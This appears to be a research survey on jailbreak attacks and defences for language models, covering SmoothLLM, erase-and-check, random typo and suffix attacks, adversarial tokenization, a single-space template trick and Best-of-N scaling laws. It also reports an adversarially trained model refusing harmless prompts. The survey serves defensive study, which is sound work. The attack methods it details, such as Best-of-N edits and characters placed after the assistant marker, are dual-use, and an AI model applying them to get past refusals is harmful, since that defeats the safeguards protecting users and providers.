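Here P is the request alone. The proof is that one of the shortened versions must equal P, so certifying the defence only requires measuring the filter on harmful requests without any attack. A filter made from Llama 2 flagged 92% of AdvBench's 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller classifier, flagged all of 120 test requests after training on the other 400. Those 120 come from the same set as the training data, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would flag other kinds of requests.

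Erase-and-check's guarantee is stronger than SmoothLLM's in that it assumes nothing about the suffix S except its length. SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on k-instability, a property of the suffix, and an attacker who knows about the noise can search for a suffix with a larger k. Repeating an attempt against erase-and-check doesn't help the attacker either if the filter is deterministic, as the DistilBERT one is.

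Kumar and colleagues also show why they block a prompt when even one version is flagged, instead of taking a majority vote. If the procedure erased up to d tokens and took a vote, a suffix longer than d/2 would leave some of its tokens in most versions, and the attacker might have fooled the filter on all of those. Voting could therefore certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

The single-flag rule causes false alarms. For example, a customer might ask the bank's chatbot "How do I make dough last until payday?", a legitimate question that becomes "How do I make dough" after four removals. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts to reduce such errors. With up to 20 erased tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of their safe prompts and the DistilBERT version passed 98%.

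The procedure as described covers only strings at the end of the prompt. To cover a block inserted anywhere, it has to try erasing every contiguous stretch of up to d tokens. To cover single tokens scattered through the prompt, which Kumar and colleagues call infusion, it has to try erasing every subset of up to d tokens, and the number of versions grows roughly as nᵈ for a prompt of n tokens. With DistilBERT, this took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

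### Edited requests have no suffix to break

Neither guarantee covers "How do I bqke rye bre;d?", because the prompt has no separable suffix S. The suffix length m_S in SmoothLLM's formula is therefore zero. Noise can't change k characters of an empty suffix, so the formula gives α = 0, and the proposition also requires k to be no larger than m_S. The 2025 certificate fails in the same way because it too depends on the number of changed suffix characters.

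Treating the whole edited request as S and leaving G empty probably wouldn't repair this. k-instability would then mean that a few more typos reliably defeat the attack, and there is little reason to expect that. Another swap gives something like "How do I bqke rye bze;d?", which is still a misspelling of the same question. An attacker who relies on random typos draws one sample from a distribution, and SmoothLLM draws N more from much the same distribution.

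The noise might even help the attacker. SmoothLLM sends misspelled copies of every request to the main model, including requests that arrive in clean text. If refusal training covers misspelled requests poorly, as Vega and colleagues suggest, some of those copies will get answers that the clean request would not. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) shows that noise can help an attack, although its attack uses examples in the prompt instead of typos. When SmoothLLM was tested against this attack on Llama 2, inserting characters reduced the ASR somewhat, patches had little effect, and swaps raised it. A manual check found that most of the responses did contain harmful content, so judge error doesn't fully explain the rise.

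Erase-and-check can't recover the original either, since removing tokens never turns "bqke" back into "bake". Pure insertions are a partial exception. If the attacker writes "br#ead" and the tokeniser makes "#" a separate token, the infusion version will at some point erase it and check "bread". But if the inserted character merges with its neighbours into different tokens, no erasure restores the word. The guarantee doesn't cover replacements or reorderings, though the filter may still recognise a misspelled question about bread. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the request itself as future work.

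### What ordinary users pay

SmoothLLM calls the main model N times for every prompt, and N is typically up to 20. Robey and colleagues point out that this is far fewer than GCG's 256,000 queries. But the comparison understates the defence's overhead, because an attacker can run the search once and reuse a suffix that works on many requests, while the defender must make N calls for every customer's prompt.

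SmoothLLM also makes the model's answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, SmoothLLM with 5% noise and 20 copies lowered Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Accuracy drops more on instructions with exact requirements. In a 2026 test of such instructions by Lin and colleagues, SmoothLLM lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 19.8% on Vicuna, from 61.6% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5 and from 63.2% to 44.0% on GPT-3.5. In one of their examples, the user asked for a letter entirely in lower case, but the model used capitals when the prompt contained a few stray brackets.

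Erase-and-check did about as badly in the same test, with 19.3% on Vicuna and 34.4% on Qwen2.5. These results are hard to reconcile with the 97% and 98% that Kumar and colleagues reported on safe prompts. Their prompts were general-knowledge questions of at most 33 tokens, such as how solar energy works, and the filters may also have differed.

A defender can avoid much of this loss by using the noisy copies only for the vote. In the version that Lin and colleagues use, the model answers the original, undamaged prompt if more than half of the copies got an answer, and otherwise the user receives one of the refusals. Robey and colleagues tried a similar change and found that performance on ordinary instructions returned to the undefended level. (Their description appears to have the two outcomes reversed. As printed, it would return the answer to the attacked prompt whenever the noise had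 defeated the attack.)

More noise doesn't always make SmoothLLM safer, at least by the usual measures. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested it on GCG prompts that had all worked on an undefended Vicuna. The defended model recognised and refused 86% of them at 5% and 10% noise, but only 24% at 30%. Much of the drop reflects the scoring. The model often replies to a heavily garbled prompt by saying it doesn't understand, which Ji and colleagues don't count as a refusal. Robey and colleagues saw the same effect in their attack success rates, because several common judges mark such a reply as a jailbreak. The reply gives the attacker nothing, so these figures understate the protection. Heavy noise is still a problem for ordinary users, who get the same reply to harmless questions.

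### How it has fared against attackers who adapt

Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's random edits don't provide, so the researchers attacked a differentiable stand-in and transferred the resulting suffixes to SmoothLLM. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is rather weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, because the test covers one kind of search and still relies on a suffix of tuned gibberish.

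Attacks that don't use gibberish did much better against SmoothLLM. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adapted one to SmoothLLM's noise. In its strongest setting, the attack kept an attack success rate of about 80% or more on Llama 2 for all three kinds of noise and every noise level tested, up to 20%.

In one test, Lin and colleagues compared several attacks, including GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model writes a readable prompt and revises it according to the target's answers. The ordinary version of PAIR ran against the undefended model, and the adaptive version ran directly against the defended one. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

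| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM | Adaptive PAIR, SmoothLLM | Adaptive PAIR, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2 | 8.6 | 98 | 52 | 60 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4 | 0.8 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 12.0 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | not tested | 56 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

SmoothLLM still works as intended against searched suffixes on the two older open models. On Qwen2.5 it removed only about a third of GCG's successes, so suffixes aren't equally fragile on every model. It helps somewhat against readable prompts, but attackers who adapt to it recover part of what they lost. Ji and colleagues found much the same in 2024 on a larger Vicuna, where adaptive PAIR got past SmoothLLM in 44% to 58% of cases, depending on the noise.

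Erase-and-check did better against PAIR than its guarantee would suggest, since the guarantee does not cover attacks that rewrite the request. It was weaker against AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several strategies for writing readable prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo, without being adapted to the defence, succeeded in 14% of cases on Llama 2 and in 34% to 40% on the other three models. All four models were old when Lin and colleagues ran these tests, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

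*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest adaptive evaluation, did not include SmoothLLM or erase-and-check. It tested twelve other defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the twelve were separate filters that look for prompt injections. An automated search that could see the filter's score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues also found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. The failure of a gradient-based attack, as in SmoothLLM's early test, is therefore weak evidence that a defence is sound. In a subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively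 succeeded in every scenario.

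## An experiment that compares random strings with random edits of the request

SmoothLLM adds random typos to a prompt to protect the model, while Vega and colleagues (2024) tested random typos as an attack. They put random strings beside some copies of a request and made random edits within others, keeping the models, requests, budget and judge the same. Their experiment is therefore the most direct test of whether the two differ. The models are now old, so the attacks' success rates are mostly of historical interest, but the difference between strings and edits appeared in every model.

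### An attacker who learns nothing

Vega and colleagues test an attack that takes almost no skill. The attacker, whom they call a "stochastic monkey", sends 25 random variants of each request and uses no feedback.

The number of random characters is 5% of the prompt's length, rounded down. The question "How do I bake rye bread for my sister's birthday party on Sunday?" has 65 characters, so it gets three.

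| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Added string, at the end | "How do I bake rye bread for my sister's birthday party on Sunday? 7k}" |
| Added string, at the start | "7k} How do I bake rye bread for my sister's birthday party on Sunday?" |
| Added string, at a random point | "How do I bake rye bre7k}ad for my sister's birthday party on Sunday?" |
| Edit, replacement | "How do I bqke rye bread for my si;ter's birthday par4y on Sunday?" |
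| Edit, insertion | "How do I bak}e rye bread for my sis7ter's birthday party on Sunkday?" |
| Edit, deletion | "How do I bke rye bread for my siter's birthday pary on Sunday?" |

Placing the random string at a random point in the prompt has features of both a random string and a random edit. In a prompt of 20 to 39 characters, 5% comes to a single character, so this is the same operation as an insertion.

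Vega and colleagues tested 17 open models. Fourteen were ordinary releases from the Llama, Mistral, Phi, Qwen, Vicuna and Zephyr families, and three were versions of these with extra training against jailbreaks. Each model was given the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench. The judge compared each answer with the original request, not the garbled one.

The models used greedy decoding, which appends the most likely next token at each step, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. An unchanged request therefore had only one chance to succeed, while the monkey had 25.

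### Why the threshold differs by kind

With cⱼ again standing for the judge's verdict (1 or 0) on the j-th of k responses, a request counts as a *(k, γ)-success* if

(1/k) Σⱼ cⱼ > γ.

With γ = 0, one compliant response is enough. (SmoothLLM uses the same formula for its vote.)

To measure how often the judge's mistakes produced a false success, three of the researchers divided 1,220 sets of 25 responses between them and marked whether any response in each set complied. With γ = 0, the judge found a success in 19.7% of the sets where replacement had failed, but in only 5.5% of the failed sets for strings added at the start. Using the same threshold for both would have counted more of the judge's mistakes as successes for the edits than for the strings.

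Vega and colleagues therefore chose, for each kind, the γ that minimised the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. This γ was 0 for unchanged requests and for strings at the start or end, 0.04 for insertion and deletion, and 0.08 for replacement and for strings at a random point. With 25 tries, these thresholds require at least one, two and three compliant responses, respectively.

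For replacement, the stricter rule cut the false positives to 4.9%, but it also missed 10.2% of the real successes. γ corrects for the judge's errors and doesn't reflect what a real attacker needs, which is only one good answer.

### Edits beat strings

The table shows the main results for eight models. Gains are in percentage points over the unchanged request, averaged over the three kinds of string or the three kinds of edit. For the results in the right half, the models sampled their answers at random, and the unchanged request also got 25 tries.

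| Model | Unchanged, 1 greedy answer (%) | Gain from strings | Gain from edits | Unchanged, 25 sampled answers (%) | Gain from strings | Gain from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | +4.6 | +13.6 | 23.6 | −3.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | +1.8 | +12.1 | 38.7 | −8.8 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | +3.8 | +7.0 | 23.6 | −5.5 | −3.3 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | +6.8 | +20.2 | 33.3 | −6.9 | +5.8 |
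| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | +9.8 | +19.1 | 71.6 | −10.6 | −3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | +17.6 | +20.4 | 89.3 | −4.4 | −1.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | +10.0 | +18.6 | 76.7 | −21.8 | −14.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6 | +8.3 | +10.7 | 97.1 | −1.9 | −1.3 |

With greedy decoding, edits raised success by at least 10 points on seven of the eight models. Edits raised it about twice as much as strings did on several models, and far more than twice as much on Llama 3. The difference was small on Mistral and Zephyr, which had no explicit safety training and answered most requests anyway. Edits also raised success more than strings on average in the other nine models, although the difference was only a fraction of a point on one of the specially trained ones. Vega and colleagues tested GPT-4o separately through OpenAI's API, and found an average gain of about 3 points from strings and 6 from edits.

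The strings may have done even worse than this. The chosen thresholds reduce the judge's errors but don't remove them, and for strings at the end of the prompt the false-positive rate stayed at 12.5%. If π is the true share of requests that got a compliant answer, the measured share is

(1 − false-negative rate) · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π).

Solving for π gives a rough correction. For strings at the end, the measured share averages 46.5% over the eight models, and the false-negative rate is 2.7%, so π = (0.465 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.027 − 0.125) ≈ 0.40. The same calculation for all the kinds gives:

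| Kind | Measured success (%) | Corrected success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 38.5 | 40 |
| String at the end | 46.5 | 40 |
| String at the start | 46.3 | 45 |
| String at a random point | 46.4 | 48 |
| Insertion | 52.4 | 55 |
| Deletion | 55.3 | 55 |
| Replacement | 53.5 | 57 |

The corrected figures could easily be off by several points, because the error rates combine results from different models and come from fewer than two hundred labelled sets per kind (if the sets were spread evenly). Even so, judge error may explain most of the apparent gain from a random suffix, though it clearly doesn't explain most of the gain from edits.

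The monkey is weak compared with an attacker who uses feedback. PAIR raised success on Llama 3 by 75 points with 27 queries, while the best kind of random change raised it by 25 points (both with γ = 0). Some of that difference is illusory, because PAIR can change what the request asks for. In one example from Vega and colleagues, the original request was for an insulting reply to a social media post. PAIR got past the refusal by asking for a tactful review instead. The model produced something close to constructive criticism, and the judge counted it as a success. When the request was changed only by a few random typos, it still asked for an insult, and the model wrote one.

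### What the extra tries contribute

The left half of the table compares 25 tries with one, so part of the gain might come from trying more often. The right half tests this possibility. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at which they sometimes choose a less likely token, so even the unchanged request could get 25 different answers.

Most of the edits' advantage over the unchanged request disappeared. Edits still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, but did slightly worse than plain repetition on four models and much worse on Vicuna. The pattern was similar at a temperature of 1.0.

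The comparison is somewhat unfair to the edits, though. An edited request needed two or three compliant responses to count, while the unchanged request needed only one. That lenient threshold probably suits a single greedy answer better than 25 sampled ones, which give the judge more chances to err. If γ is 0 for everything, edits stay ahead on seven of the eight models, by 19 points on Phi 3 and by half a point on Zephyr. But this rule favours the edits, because the judge makes more mistakes on them. The true advantage is probably between the two results, and under either rule it is smaller than with greedy decoding.

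Random suffixes did worse than plain repetition on all eight models, by 1 to 21 points, and the threshold can't explain this because theirs was always 0. If the target samples its answers, as many chatbots do, an attacker would have been better off asking the same question again than adding random characters after it. The gap between edits and strings remained on every model and at both temperatures.

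All of this holds for 25 tries, and an attacker who may try thousands of times is a different case.

### Is it the tokens?

Vega and colleagues' hypothesis about unfamiliar token sequences would also explain why random edits work better than random strings. An edit breaks up the request's own tokens, whereas a suffix leaves them almost unchanged, so the model still receives a familiar forbidden request, followed by random characters.

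The corrected figures fit this idea fairly well. Success is lowest for strings outside the request, a little higher for a string that may break one word, and highest for edits that break several words. But the same order would appear if models recognised forbidden requests by their spelling, independently of token boundaries.

Separating the two explanations requires changing the tokens without changing the characters. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) did this in *Adversarial Tokenization*. The Llama 3 tokeniser normally divides "penguin" into p·enguin, but peng·uin spells the same word with other tokens from the vocabulary. For one harmful request, they drew random divisions at increasing distances from the normal one and scored how fully three small models complied. The normal division tended to get the lowest scores. In Llama 3, compliance rose with distance and then fell, perhaps because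 the model understood the request less well.

Geh and colleagues also searched for effective divisions. On AdvBench this raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.02 to 0.28 for Llama 3, from 0.02 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 and from 0.02 to 0.21 for OLMo 2. Unusual tokens can therefore weaken a refusal even when every character is intact. (A user who can send only text can't do this, because the provider's tokeniser will divide the text in the normal way.)

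This makes the hypothesis plausible but doesn't show how much of the typos' effect comes from tokenization. A closer test would pair each edited request with a clean copy split into about as many tokens. If tokenization explains the effect, the clean copy should get past refusals nearly as often. Another test would repeat the experiment on models that read single bytes, where replacing a letter changes one token and splits none. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between random edits and random strings should be much smaller in these models.

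### Whether equal counts are equal strength

The experiment gives random strings and random edits the same number of characters, but the edits damage more words. Replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, while a suffix of the same size damages none. Edits can also change more tokens per character. A suffix of 25 random characters adds about 22 tokens on Zephyr's tokeniser, a little under one per character, while the single typo in "breqd" caused four token edits in the toy tokeniser. A comparison at equal token damage would allow a longer suffix.

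When Vega and colleagues raised the strength from 5% to 7.5% and then 10%, the gains from random edits tended to grow, while the gains from random strings hardly changed. A longer suffix therefore probably wouldn't have helped, and the gap is unlikely to be due to the 5% setting. They conclude that safety training lets models "ignore" a continuous block of noise that leaves the request's tokens mostly unchanged.

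However, each edit makes the request harder to read, which limits how many can be made. Adding a suffix leaves the request itself readable, so its length isn't limited in this way. No single scale measures the strength of both, so results at several strengths are much more informative than one comparison at a matched count.

### Training against suffixes of one length

One of the three specially trained models was a version of Zephyr trained with R2D2, a method published with HarmBench. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, in which developers run an attack during training and teach the model to refuse the resulting prompts. The attack used to train this model was GCG, with suffixes always 20 tokens long. Vega and colleagues tested the model with random suffixes of 5 to 50 characters, of which the 25-character suffix comes closest to the training length.

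Ordinary Zephyr complied at least once in 25 tries with about 94% to 96% of the harmful requests, whatever the length of the suffix. The R2D2 version did so with 71% of requests when the suffix had 5 characters, 26% when it had 25, and about 20% when it had 40 to 50. Its protection thus extended to suffixes longer than those in training but was much weaker against shorter ones. Vega and colleagues point out that image classifiers usually do the opposite, resisting only changes smaller than those they were trained on.

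Vega and colleagues also added the same suffixes to 80 harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. R2D2 complied in 82% of cases when the suffix had 5 characters, but in only 45% with 25 and 41% with 50, while ordinary Zephyr stayed above 84% at every length. Many of R2D2's refusals were the exact sentence used in its adversarial training. The model seems to have learned, in part, to refuse anything followed by enough gibberish, so it would often refuse a harmless request that accidentally ended in a long run of random characters.

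The results for edits support the same conclusion. R2D2 lowered the success rate of replacement by 27 points and insertion by 23, but it lowered the success rate of deletion, the only edit that adds no strange characters to the prompt, by only 10.

Length works differently when the attacker searches for the suffix. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five models against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training at 20 tokens lowered the ASR by at least 30% in every test, so protection again extended to longer suffixes. But for GCG the ASR rose with the ratio

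√(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training),

which means that longer suffixes were harder to resist, not easier. A search can use the additional tokens to find something more effective. In a random string they only make the gibberish more conspicuous. Fu and colleagues checked the models' usefulness on a standard set of instructions, which would not reveal whether they had started to refuse harmless prompts with a suffix.

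Vega and colleagues suggest including perturbed harmless prompts in training. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) supports this with evidence from tokenisation. One of its models, trained only on harmful requests, refused 46.5% of ordinary instructions in their normal tokenisation and 61% of a set of safe prompts that only sound dangerous. Versions trained for consistent behaviour showed no significant rise in refusals of ordinary instructions.

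### A single character in a different place

Random suffixes did little in Vega's experiment, but a single added character can have a very large effect if the attacker can put it elsewhere. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found this through a mistake in another experiment. Chat software wraps each message in a template that ends with a marker to open the assistant's turn. The researchers added one space after that marker, so the space was the last thing the model read before its answer.

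On 100 requests from AdvBench, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna 7B, from 21% to 58% for Mistral 7B and from 0% to 37% for Qwen2-72B. Llama 2 stayed at 0%, and Llama 3 reached only 3%. The judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and its verdicts matched manual labels for 74 of 80 answers checked.

This is an added string chosen by a fixed rule. It doesn't vary between tries and contains nothing from the request. Lin, Brown and colleagues' explanation also has little to do with the request. Tokenisers normally merge a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In a sample of web text, the next token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenisers they examined. A model that begins its answer with a number is starting a list, which is hard to turn into a refusal.

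Vicuna began 82% of its answers with a number when the space was added. But the original Llama 7B never did, and its ASR still rose from 1% to 92%, so the explanation covers only some of the models. Training Vicuna on 1,000 examples that began with a space reduced the ASR to 23%, compared with 99% after the same training without the space. Other punctuation marks still worked.

This method leaves the request's tokens unchanged, so breaking them up can't be the only way to defeat a refusal. The result doesn't contradict Vega and colleagues, whose suffixes sat inside the user's message, before the rest of the template. An ordinary user can't write anything after the template. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) mention that someone could tamper with a template in a shared software library, and that an engineer could easily add the space by accident. They present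 the method as a probe of how models behave, not as a practical attack.

Some closed models let developers write the beginning of the answer, which gives similar access. With that access, the space had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and didn't help against GPT-3.5, but the most effective single characters raised the attack success rate from 0% to 33% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5.

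Vicuna 7B appears in both experiments. A random suffix took it from 41% to 51% in 25 tries, and a fixed space took it from 3% to 100% in one try. The experiments used different requests and judges, and let the attacker write in different parts of the model's input, so these figures don't show that a fixed character is stronger than a random string.

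## Best-of-N and the attacker who may try thousands of times

Vega and colleagues' random attacker stopped after 25 tries per request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, gave a very similar attacker up to 10,000 tries and got past the refusals of every leading model they tested. Those models date from 2024, so the success rates are historical, but the attack is still a common way to measure how risk grows with the number of tries.

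### The attack and its results

On each try, a program makes a new, randomly altered copy of the request, sends it to the model and has a judge grade the answer. The program stops at the first success or after N tries. To make each copy, the program shuffles letters inside words, changes the case of letters and replaces an occasional character. "How do I bake rye bread?" might become "hOw Do I BkAe ryF baErd?". Hughes and colleagues chose edits that left the request readable to a person.

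A Best-of-N attacker makes random edits to a request. The attacker needs only black-box access and uses feedback to decide when to stop, but not to choose the next edit.

The test used 159 HarmBench requests, leaving out those that involve copyright or need extra context. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers read every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the forbidden request. The table gives the ASR per request, in per cent.

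| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 | 74 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 85 | 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 63 | 78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | 85 | 92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 42 | 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 30 | 50 |

A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (one request in 159) and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The hand checks probably make the figures for 10,000 tries a little too low. The program stopped trying a request once GPT-4o flagged an answer. If a person then overruled GPT-4o, the request counted as a failure, although a real attacker would have kept trying.

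### Editing and asking again

The rise from 0.6% to 78% on Sonnet combines two changes, since the attacker both edited the request and tried far more often. To separate them, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unedited request 500 times. Their text reports that 500 edited tries reached 24% on Gemini Pro, 56% on GPT-4o and 68% on Sonnet, which was 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times the rate without edits. It has evidently swapped two of the models, because the paper's own cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet. If each multiple belongs to the percentage it was printed with, the results were roughly these:

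| Model | 500 unedited tries | 500 edited tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 23% |

Luo and Han (2026) provide a rough check in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They sent 100 plain requests to GPT-4o up to 80 times each, and 11 of the requests succeeded. That fits a success rate of 19% at 500 tries much better than one of 2.5%, although their requests and judge were different.

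The edits therefore accounted for nearly all the successes on Sonnet, but more than a quarter of those on GPT-4o would have come from repeating the same question unchanged.

This seems to conflict with Vega's experiment, where most of the edits' advantage disappeared once the unedited request also got 25 sampled answers. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because the results also differ on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Vega's edits did slightly worse on it than plain repetition. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 tries with Best-of-N's edits, and successful requests rose from 52 in 100 without edits to 89 with them. Best-of-N changes far more of each prompt than Vega's 5%, and it had four times as many tries. Vega's stricter threshold for edited requests may also have contributed.

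Edits matter most when the model's answers vary little on their own. At temperature 0, where repeated answers hardly differ, 500 unedited tries gained almost nothing except on Gemini Pro. Best-of-N still worked at that temperature, though its ASR after 10,000 tries fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini Pro, the largest drop. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack works by adding variety to the model's input, not through any particular edit. They looked for patterns that distinguished the successful edits and found none.

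If neither the prompt nor the model's sampling varies, 100 tries amount to one try counted 100 times. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in an early version of their own test, and they recommend reporting how many of the responses were distinct.

Repeated sampling also strengthens other attacks. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added it to existing attacks and raised their success rates by up to 37%.

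### Successful prompts mostly fail the next time

Hughes and colleagues resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, ranging from 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts either nearly always worked or nearly always failed, but the average success rate was only slightly higher.

A first success is therefore partly luck. This may not matter to the attacker, who needs only one good answer, but it matters much more to someone investigating a reported jailbreak. If a prompt works 30% of the time, a single rerun will fail 70% of the time, and ten reruns will all fail about 3% of the time. Less reliable prompts will often fail ten times in a row, so failing to reproduce a jailbreak is weak evidence that the developer has fixed it.

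Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, treats the two kinds of luck separately. In this model, each request has a basic level of difficulty, each random edit raises a barrier of random height, and each answer to that edited prompt is another attempt to cross the same barrier. An attacker therefore has two budgets: the number of edits and the number of answers to each. Asking again after an unlucky edit helps less than a new edit would, because the barrier stays where it was. (Most of Biroli's tests added noise to a model's internal representation of the text. A smaller test used Best-of-N's character edits.)

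### The fitted law

Hughes and colleagues fitted the growth of ASR with a power law:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a sets the starting level and b sets how quickly further tries help. As an illustration, the two rounded figures for Sonnet are enough to find both constants. The natural logarithm gives −log(0.41) ≈ 0.892 at 100 tries and −log(0.78) ≈ 0.248 at 10,000. Dividing one equation by the other removes a:

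0.892 / 0.248 ≈ 3.59 = 100^b, so b = log(3.59) / log(100) ≈ 0.28.

Putting b back into the first equation gives a ≈ 0.892 × 3.59 ≈ 3.2. At 1,000 tries, the law predicts −log(ASR) ≈ 0.47, or an ASR of about 62%. The measured value was 62.7%.

That test is easy because 1,000 lies between the two points used for the fit. Predicting beyond the data is harder. When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the ASR at 10,000, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, and tended to underestimate the final ASR where it was high.

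With b ≈ 0.28, multiplying the number of tries by ten nearly halves −log(ASR), so each further gain takes far more tries than the last. If the law continued to hold, the ASR against Sonnet would reach about 88% after 100,000 tries per request and 95% after roughly three million.

The growth is slow because some requests are far harder than others. If every try at a request has the same chance of success, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on Hughes's data and found that individual requests did follow exponential curves. The slower curve appears only in the average across requests.

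As a made-up example, suppose the bank's forbidden cooking questions fall into four equal groups, and a single edited try succeeds with probability 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, depending on the group. The table gives the percentage of questions with at least one success.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
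| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 63 |
| All questions | 19 | 43 | 68 | 91 |

Attacks on each group go from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding within about two columns. The bottom row climbs steadily because there is always a harder group on which attacks are just starting to succeed. Its −log(ASR) roughly halves at each of the first two steps, from 1.66 to 0.83 to 0.38, much as Sonnet's does. At the last step it falls to about a quarter of its previous value, 0.10, because no harder group is left.

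Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. For Sonnet's b of 0.28, the density is proportional to p^(−0.72), which becomes very large near zero, so a substantial share of the requests must be extremely hard. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests. Every request succeeded within the budget, and its curve rose faster than a power law, like the last column of the example.

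The number of tries an attack needs seems to depend largely on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The exception was a model with circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful processing inside the model. Its ranking correlated with the others at only 0.3 to 0.5.

Two papers from 2026 dispute the exact form of the curve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This again gives a power law, but for the share of requests with no success so far. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points. The naive method, which treats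 a request with no success in 100 tries as impossible, was off by 12 points.

Biroli argues that no fixed exponent is right, because the exponent rises slowly with N. If so, a forecast from a small test would be too low for a determined attacker. Existing forecasts have mostly erred in that direction. Hughes's were too low for the weaker models, as were three of Feng's four for character edits. But Biroli tested only open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and with a few hundred requests it's hard to tell a changing exponent from a test set that is running out of hard requests.

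The number of tries can also reverse the ranking of attacks, so any comparison of their strength needs to state the attempt budget. Feng and colleagues compared Best-of-N's edits with a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, using both against GPT-4.1-mini. The suffixes did better on a single try, but the edits overtook them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the edits had succeeded on 93% of requests and the suffixes on 75%. (With a second judge, the figures were 89% and 72%.) The suffix model was trained on Llama 3 rather than GPT-4.1-mini, so this result doesn't show that edits beat suffixes in general.

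### Who can send 10,000 requests?

Money is hardly an obstacle. Hughes and colleagues put the cost of a 10,000-try run at $866 for GPT-4o and $3,428 for Gemini Pro, including the judge that grades the responses. The harder part is sending 10,000 garbled versions of one forbidden question without the provider noticing, which the experiment doesn't test. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which also supplied credits for the project, so their access is weak evidence of what an unknown customer could do.

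A *rate limit* slows the attack but still allows the early tries, which are the most productive. Suppose the bank allows each customer 100 messages a day. An attacker would need 100 days to make 10,000 tries at one question, but only one day to make the first 100. On Sonnet, those first 100 account for more than half of all the successes. On the Gemini models they account for only 22% to 30%, so the same limit would protect those models better.

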